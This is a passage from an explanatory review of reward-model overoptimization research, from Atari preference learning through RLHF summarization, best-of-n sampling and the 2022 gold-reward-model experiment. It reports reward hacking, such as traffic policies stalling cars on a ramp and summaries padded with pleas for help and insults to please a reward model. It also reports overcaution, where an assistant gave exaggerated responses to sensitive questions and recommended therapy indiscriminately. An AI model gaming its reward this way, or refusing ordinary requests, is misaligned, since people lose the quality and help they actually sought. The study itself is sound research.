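Such a policy may be doing what the contractor asked for through the labels, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that optimization made it worse at achieving the contractor's goal. Synthetic labels remove most of this ambiguity, but they leave out mistakes and preferences that a system trained on real human labels would have to handle.

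Christiano and colleagues found a smaller gap in their robotics tasks, where a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. In the Ant task, human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Human labels for a single Atari run were cheap in both projects. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, one person would need about nine hours to complete their full schedule. Synthetic labels were more useful for increasing the number of runs, since they let Ibarz and colleagues repeat nine games under many conditions without hiring anyone.

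### A proxy that omits part of the goal

Overoptimization can also occur when the proxy is correct about everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where a person cares about L attributes but the proxy depends on only J < L of them. More of any attribute is always better, but every attribute uses up a limited resource.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, but the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

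Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.78 each, and the optimizer changes both quantities in each pair equally without wasting resources.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 18.81 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.00 | 19.66 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
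| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because the attributes are squared, raising a large attribute by one unit uses more of the resource than raising a small one. Early on, giving up a little diversity frees enough of the resource for a larger gain in revenue. After all four attributes reach 5, each further increase in the proxy attributes lowers the others by more than it adds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the true utility for all six pairs of proxy attributes, and in every case it ends below its starting value.

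Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then, whatever the optimization algorithm, fully optimizing any proxy that rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one will push the true utility below any chosen level.

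Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of conditions that is easier to check, based on the sensitivity of each attribute i:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the utility, C is the amount of the resource used and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. The first part of the theorem's conditions holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and approaches zero as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource.

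For instance, suppose an attribute with value s adds s to utility and uses s + eˢ of the resource. When a proxy attribute is at 3, raising it further uses the resource at a rate of 1 + e³, or about 21 per unit. Lowering an omitted attribute that is already deeply negative frees only about 1 per unit, so it must fall by about 21 units for each unit the proxy gains, a net utility loss of about 20. When the proxy is at 5, the net loss is about 148 per unit, and it keeps growing as the proxy rises.

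The recommendation example shows a rise and fall but not an unlimited loss, although the paper says that it meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. In the example, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so lowering an attribute further below zero uses more of the resource. No attribute can fall below −10, and maximizing this proxy leaves the omitted attributes at zero.

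The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep utility rising until the sensitivities become equal by regularly choosing a new proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, provided the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. The continuing labels in the Atari experiments also update the proxy, but the annotator corrects the reward model's errors and does not choose which attributes it covers.

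Gao and colleagues describe the curves from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy experiments as "very similar" to their own, but the similarity is in shape. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell varied the number of optimization iterations and the choice of proxy attributes. An iteration has no fixed meaning outside their program, so it can't serve as a common unit of optimization pressure. Their proxy is also a formula rather than a trained model, so it has no reward-model size to vary.

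### Hand-written proxies and more capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable policies do more damage when trained on a bad proxy reward. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. They then trained policy networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured each policy's true reward.

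| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Does the true reward fall? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
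| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

The sudden falls in true reward, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, come from changes in behavior. In one traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge while only slightly disturbing other traffic. Above a certain size, the networks learn to stop their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises, but the people on the ramp never complete their commutes. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen little sign of this.

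In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political damage from restricting people before they saw signs of an outbreak. The insulin policies got worse gradually. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. The paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Avoiding one visit therefore pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

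A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and at its highest proxy score. It was lower for the trained policies but still positive almost everywhere, and negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed. The proxies with very high correlations caused no harm.

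Pan and colleagues treated capability as a form of optimization power and varied four measures of it: network size, the number of training steps in Riverraid, the precision of the controls in traffic, and the rate of testing for infections in the COVID simulation. These measures can give different results. The Riverraid proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight is classed as harmless in the table, where network size varies. But when the researchers trained a policy for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The study had no common scale for comparing a network ten times larger with a run ten times longer. The size sweep also covered only the policy, because all the rewards were handwritten formulas.

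Pan and colleagues did calculate distances between policies, but to detect harmful policies without access to the true reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is an average of two KL divergences. By the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a harmful policy was farther from the trusted policy than an acceptable one was 89% of the time on one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the COVID simulation. Guessing would give 50%, so a policy's distance from a trusted one did not reliably indicate whether it was harmful.

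## Summarization in 2020: a curve drawn with human judges

In Atari, the game supplied the true reward, but a written summary has no such score, so OpenAI's researchers had to pay people to judge the summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and optimized them to different degrees against a reward model. Human preference for the summaries rose and then fell as optimization increased.

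### Labelers who rewarded copying

The project followed an earlier one that had problems with its human judges. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 60,000 human choices of the best of four summaries. The resulting policies were "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant material at the start.

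The researchers had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not mentioned copying. Copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The labelers preferred the policies' summaries even to reference summaries written by people. On Reddit posts, the researchers picked the same summary as the labelers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would produce 25% agreement.

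Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of people whose labels trained it. A high rating from that group shows that the policy has learned what the labelers reward, but they may be rewarding the wrong thing.

### The task and the labels

For the 2020 project, the researchers defined the true goal as producing the best possible summaries, in their own judgment, in fewer than 48 tokens. A good summary had to convey the post faithfully to someone who saw only the summary. The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries by their authors. Filtering left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

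The researchers could not make all the comparisons themselves, so they hired about 80 contractors and, according to OpenAI, paid them by the hour. New labelers practiced on a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. In the main task, they wrote how they understood each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

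On pairs of summaries from one of the basic models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so the 77% isn't directly comparable with the 46% from 2019. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement was 73%.

The public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The main models, built like GPT-3, had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues first trained each one to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, then used the resulting supervised model as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

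The method worked well at moderate levels of optimization. Labelers preferred summaries from the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries.

### Lowering the KL penalty

To find out how much optimization a reward model could take, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it. This version had 1.3 billion parameters, and its training set, by the counts in the paper's appendix, contained about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, β, in the reward:

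R(y) = r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for summary y, π is the policy and π₀ is the supervised model. On average, the second term subtracts β times the KL divergence. A policy that maximized this reward exactly would give each summary a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the supervised model and the less the scores influence it. The three invented answers from the introduction illustrate this. They have initial probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and true values of 0, 1 and 0.

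| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

Each value of the penalty β gives one point on the curve, and in the real experiment each point required a separate reinforcement learning run. Three of the policies trained against the earlier reward model used β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

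Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results alongside the preferences that the reward model predicted. Light optimization improved the policies, but with further optimization, actual preference fell below the prediction. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so policies with higher predicted preference did worse with the labelers.

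OpenAI reports that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Only about one human summary in a hundred scored higher, so the reward model's training data included few good human examples beyond this point.

### Summaries at 250 nats

The most heavily optimized policy reached a divergence of about 250 nats. Spread over 48 tokens, this is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token in its summaries is roughly 180 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model.

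One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered if he was too old. A normally optimized policy reasonably summarized the post as a question about whether it was too late for him. The 250-nat policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then mentions harm to his fitness "both personally and academically" and ends with a string of swear words and "pls".

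Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from this policy. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght", the same insult and a plea for help, whether the post is about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend. The summaries are long and poor, but they convey the rough gist of the posts.

Tests of the final reward models suggest where some of these habits came from. In one test, the researchers took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time, compared with only about a quarter for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, so a small reward model could easily have learned to reward any request for help, and a policy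 optimized against it would add one to every summary.

The reward models also favored longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In other respects the models were sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

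The earlier reward model was trained mostly on text from supervised models and human-written references, with little from optimized policies. Among those policies, best-of-63 sampling had moved furthest from its starting point, about 3.2 nats, and it appeared in fewer than 3% of the comparisons. A policy at 250 nats produced text unlike almost anything in that training data.

The researchers partly corrected this in the final version. More than half of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added involved the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. This resembles the continued labeling in the Atari experiments. But they did not repeat the reinforcement learning sweep with the final reward model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

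### A comparison with ROUGE

Before reward models, researchers often evaluated summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models: the two final ones and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about 75% as much data. They used best-of-n sampling from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, with n up to 2,048.

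Optimizing for ROUGE, a fixed formula, made human preference peak sooner and at a substantially lower level than optimizing for any of the learned reward models. ROUGE did worse even though it uses the reference summary for each post, which the reward models do not receive.

However, best-of-n covers only a short part of the range. Even n = 2,048 corresponds to a divergence of about 6.6 nats, according to a formula in the paper's appendix. The researchers also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward-model score, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

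ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved. The table shows how often different judges picked the same summary as a labeler when both summaries came from the same model.

| Judge | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
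| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Labelers also agreed with each other less often on the summaries in the last column, probably because these were closer in quality, so the drop there doesn't by itself show that the reward models had failed. ROUGE did no better than chance.

### Accuracy across sizes

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how reward models improve with scale. They trained seven models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and tested them on held-out comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human.

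Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters is a little over six doublings, and going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three. If the average rates held throughout, the larger model would add about 11 percentage points and the extra data about 3.

These measurements describe how well a reward model predicts preferences on ordinary summaries. As with the frozen reward models in Atari, they don't show how far a policy can optimize against it before quality falls. A larger reward model might move the peak to a higher divergence, raise the peak, or only slow the decline afterwards. To tell these apart, researchers would have needed a human-judged curve for each reward model size, but the 2020 project produced one curve with reinforcement learning and three with best-of-n.

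### The cost and limits of human judgment

Collecting the training data took thousands of labeler hours, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. The overoptimization test used the smaller model, but testing each new reward model would still have required training a new set of policies and collecting new human comparisons.

Greater precision also costs more because it requires more comparisons. If labelers make 200 comparisons and prefer the policy's summary in 60% of them, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A collapse like the one at 250 nats is visible with far fewer comparisons, but 200 are too few to reliably detect a decline of 2 or 3 points just after the peak.

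The curve also measures the labelers' preferences, while the stated goal was quality as the researchers judged it. Closer supervision made the copying problem of 2019 less likely to recur, but the risk that Ziegler and colleagues had described remained, because labelers from the same pool supplied the training data and judged the results. If they overvalued long summaries, the reward model would learn to do the same, and the evaluation would not count it as an error. OpenAI says the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies converged to the longest length allowed. Quality as the researchers judged it could therefore have peaked earlier than the curve suggests.

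In a separate 2019 experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had already replaced the human labeler with a cheaper judge, a small language model trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. They defined its score as the true reward and had it choose the most positive of several continuations of a book passage. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used the reward model to train a 124-million-parameter policy. With 20,000 to 60,000 synthetic labels, the policy did nearly as well on the true reward as one trained on it directly.

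Like the 2022 experiment, this one used a learned model as the true reward, trained a second model to imitate it, and measured KL divergence. But Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know how many labels the method needed. They aimed for a fixed divergence of 8 nats in the runs that compared different numbers of labels, so those runs could not show how the true reward changes as the divergence grows.

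## Best-of-n sampling and held-out reward models, 2020–2022

OpenAI's researchers trained a separate policy for each point on the reinforcement learning curve in their 2020 summarization project and paid people to judge the summaries. Over the next two years, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the need for both. With best-of-n sampling, they could calculate the amount of optimization from n alone and estimate a whole curve from one batch of answers. They could also replace most of the human judges with a second reward model, trained on labels not used to train the first.

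### Calculating the divergence

Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL divergence of best-of-n in a footnote, without a derivation:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each answer with its rank u, the share of the policy's answers that score lower on the proxy, which runs from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best. If answers never tie, a random answer's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its probability density is 1 throughout.

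Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest of n ranks. This rank is below u only if all n ranks are, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n · uⁿ⁻¹, is the new density. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new distribution:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]

The chance that −ln u exceeds t is the chance that the winning rank u is below e^(−t), which is e^(−nt). So −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, and E[ln u] = −1/n, which gives the formula.

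The calculation does not depend on the scores, so the result is the same for every policy and reward model. In reinforcement learning, however, researchers have to estimate the divergence from samples of the policy's output.

| n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

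For large n, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original distribution is almost 1 nat less than ln n. OpenAI notes in its April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's Law* that one might guess ln n, because best-of-n roughly amounts to drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution. Best-of-n is a little less selective than that, because the winner falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

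The divergence grows very slowly with n. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds only 4 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt. According to the post, reinforcement learning on summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective fell, but best-of-n needs a great deal of compute to go that far. Gao and colleagues later went that far, using n = 60,000, to test a prediction.

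### When answers repeat

The derivation fails if the policy can produce the same answer twice, because identical answers tie. OpenAI's post states the condition as the absence of point masses, meaning that no single score has a positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because it chooses from a finite set of tokens.

The three-answer example from the introduction has very large point masses. Its actual divergence is 0.14 nats at n = 2 and 1.57 at n = 16, while the formula gives 0.19 and 1.84. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives answer C, which initially had a probability of 10%. The divergence therefore can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. At n = 1,000, the formula overstates it by 3.6 nats.

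Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier papers had claimed was exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two equally likely answers. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats). Later work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), cites the formula as a bound.

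They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws produce the same answer. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats at n = 1,000 therefore requires a probability below about 1 in 200 million. A policy that writes paragraphs can easily meet this requirement, but one that answers yes or no cannot. The threshold falls as n rises, to about 1 in 720 billion at n = 60,000.

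The formula is therefore probably close to exact for experiments on long answers. Where it is wrong, it overestimates the policy's divergence, so the true score appears to peak at a higher divergence than it does.

### One batch of answers for every n

A researcher also needs the average true score of the winning answers. The obvious method is to draw n answers, pick the one with the highest proxy score, measure its true score, and repeat. Each repetition uses n answers to produce one measurement, and each new value of n requires new answers.

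Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a more efficient estimator. They draw N answers once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and average over every possible subset of n answers. They don't have to list the subsets. After sorting the answers by proxy score from worst to best, they note that the answer in position i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

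C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. From worst to best, the answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The table applies the same rule to every n, using invented true scores.

| Position by proxy score | True score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
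|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (best) | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated average true score** | | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Four answers are enough to produce a curve that rises, peaks and falls. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the quantity it estimates, but a single estimate can be far off, especially when n is close to N. At n = 4, the estimate depends only on the top-ranked answer, and one unlucky draw there would create a fall where none exists. Nakano and colleagues therefore average the estimates over many questions.

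The estimator requires a true score for every answer in the batch. For a curve up to n = 1,000, people would have to judge at least 1,000 answers to each question, so the estimator saves a lot of money only when a program assigns the scores.

### Best-of-n in WebGPT

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

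With the 175-billion-parameter model, labelers preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by the reward model, to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. The reward model scores the best of 64 above another single answer 64 times in 65 (over 98%), because the extra answer wins only if it scores highest of all 65. Some of the difference comes from labelers disagreeing about answers of similar quality, and some from the reward model's errors.

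Nakano and colleagues trained a separate validation reward model on a different part of the data and used it to estimate the curve. The validation model predicted human preference well for n up to 64. They expected it to overestimate preference at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. They reported no fall in preference within the range they tested, which ends at only 3.17 nats.

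Reinforcement learning helped less. Labelers preferred the resulting policy to the imitation model 58% of the time, although it had diverged about 12 nats from that model, nearly four times as far as best-of-64. The researchers chose that stopping point by using human judgments to compare a couple of divergence limits. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little further benefit.

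They suggest several reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 visits many more websites and selects an answer after the information has been collected. The reward model had also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. They found that the validation model predicted human preference well only when they were not using reinforcement learning.

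The validation model also replaced human judges in WebGPT's scaling experiments. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's validation score by about 0.13, and doubling the policy's size raised it by about 0.09. On the logistic scale, a gain of 0.13 corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Measuring an effect this small with human judges would take thousands of comparisons.

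### Splitting the labels in half

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment on overoptimization that centered on a held-out reward model. Crowdworkers talked with an AI assistant and compared its responses for helpfulness or harmfulness.

The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against a model from one half (the train model) and scored the policies with models from the other (the test models). The test models served as the kind of second proxy Garrabrant had recommended.

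The reward models and policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes were trained against the largest train reward model, and in another, each policy was trained against the train reward model of its own size. All seven test reward models then scored each policy, giving 49 pairs of policy and test model per set.

The train and test scores agreed closely at first. In the runs that Bai and colleagues highlight, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and the train model gave the higher score. The same gap eventually appeared in every run, but it doesn't by itself show that the true score had begun to fall.

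Comparing the two sets of runs gives the clearest evidence on reward-model size. Small policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Policies of the same sizes did better when trained against the largest reward model, so policy size can't explain the difference. However, nearly all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models. Text from small policies was therefore unfamiliar to the reward models, and the researchers had to stop some of these runs early because they became unstable.

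Bai and colleagues also found that larger test models gave more widely separated scores to small and large policies, and took this as further evidence that larger reward models are more robust. This evidence is weaker, because a more confident reward model can separate the scores more widely without being harder to exploit.

They cautioned that the experiment was not conclusive, because the train and test models might fail in the same ways. The two were trained on different labels but had the same kind of labelers and general design, so they could share biases, as the reward model and human judges could in the 2020 project.

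### Checking the scores with crowdworkers

The researchers also ran a direct test by having crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training, and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a 174-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The reward model significantly overestimated how much the policy had improved.

Part of this error had causes other than overoptimization. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation produced by other models, but in the crowdworker test it helped write the whole conversation. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its estimates moved substantially closer to their preferences. Adding up score differences may also exaggerate improvement. If version A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the reward model predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, but the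 actual rate may be lower even if its predictions for A against B and B against C are correct.

A more visible failure had occurred earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range. A policy can therefore be past the peak for one part of the goal and still short of it for another at the same KL divergence.

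### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training and across policy sizes, the reward-model score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. When they used the same reward model to train and score the policies, the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel.

Their explanation concerns small changes to the policy. The divergence is zero at the starting policy and positive everywhere else, so it has a minimum there. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance, so doubling a small change quadruples the divergence. There is no reason to expect the reward to be at a maximum or minimum at the starting policy, because nobody has optimized the policy for it yet. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain in reward, which makes the gain proportional to the square root of the divergence.

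The three invented answers show this when a policy maximizes the proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, as in the previous section. Before optimization, the proxy score averages 0.60 and the true value averages 0.40.

| β | Square root of KL | Gain in proxy score | Gain divided by square root of KL | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
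| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The proxy gain stays almost proportional to the square root of the divergence in every row, even as the true value collapses.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can gain at a given divergence. This is correct if the initial scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, in which case the limit is σ · √(2 · KL). At the divergence of best-of-1,000, the limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ on average. Best-of-n therefore gains reward efficiently for its small divergence, and Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that its tradeoff between reward and divergence is asymptotically optimal.

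The relation gave researchers a natural horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues cite it as their reason for writing their formulas in terms of d.

### A held-out judge and a gold model

A held-out reward model's estimate of human preference can be wrong. In the taxonomy's example of regressional Goodhart, an option with a proxy value of 3 had an expected goal value of 2, and a second proxy with independent noise revealed the full overstatement of 1.

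Suppose instead that half of the noise variance comes from mistakes both proxies share. The option's expected goal value is still 2, but the shared mistakes now add an average of 0.5 to both proxies. The second proxy therefore averages 2.5 and reveals only half of the overstatement. Researchers can't tell from its reading alone how much of the error is shared, so they have to go back to human judges.

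The gold reward model in the 2022 experiment avoids this problem by definition. Its scores are the true reward, so any answer it scores highly counts as good in the experiment, however strange it looks to a person. The gold model also supplies the labels that train the proxy reward model. In WebGPT and at Anthropic, people labeled the comparisons for both the optimized model and the judge, so a larger experiment required more human labels. A gold model can label as many comparisons as compute allows, and its scores have no sampling error.

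The gain in precision applies only to the gold model's preferences, so the experiment does not count it as an error when a proxy learns the gold model's biases. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. A proxy might therefore imitate the gold model more easily than it could imitate people, and the experiment would then show less overoptimization than occurs in real use.

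## The gold-reward-model experiment of October 2022

Human labels cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead, which let them run many more experiments than earlier projects. They varied the size of the proxy reward model, the amount of training data, the size of the policy and the optimization method, and described the resulting true reward with two short formulas. A revised version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023.

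### The model that defines the truth

The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts, many from users of OpenAI's models. A contractor ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which could reach a lower loss but was less stable to train and required much more compute for reinforcement learning.

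The 6-billion-parameter model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest. The models picked the same answer as a held-out labeler 69.6% of the time, while the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A policy can still exploit a model of this quality, and the InstructGPT team added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to limit overoptimization.

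The 2022 paper's only set of sample answers shows what happens when we treat this model's score as the true reward. The question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", usually answered with "a sponge". A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers, and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the best of n.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
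|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole for exploring rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model gives the pothole a higher score than the sponge, so the pothole counts as the better answer in the experiment. The gold scores for this question also jump up and down, while the paper's curves, which average over many questions, rise and fall smoothly.

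### From gold labels to optimized policies

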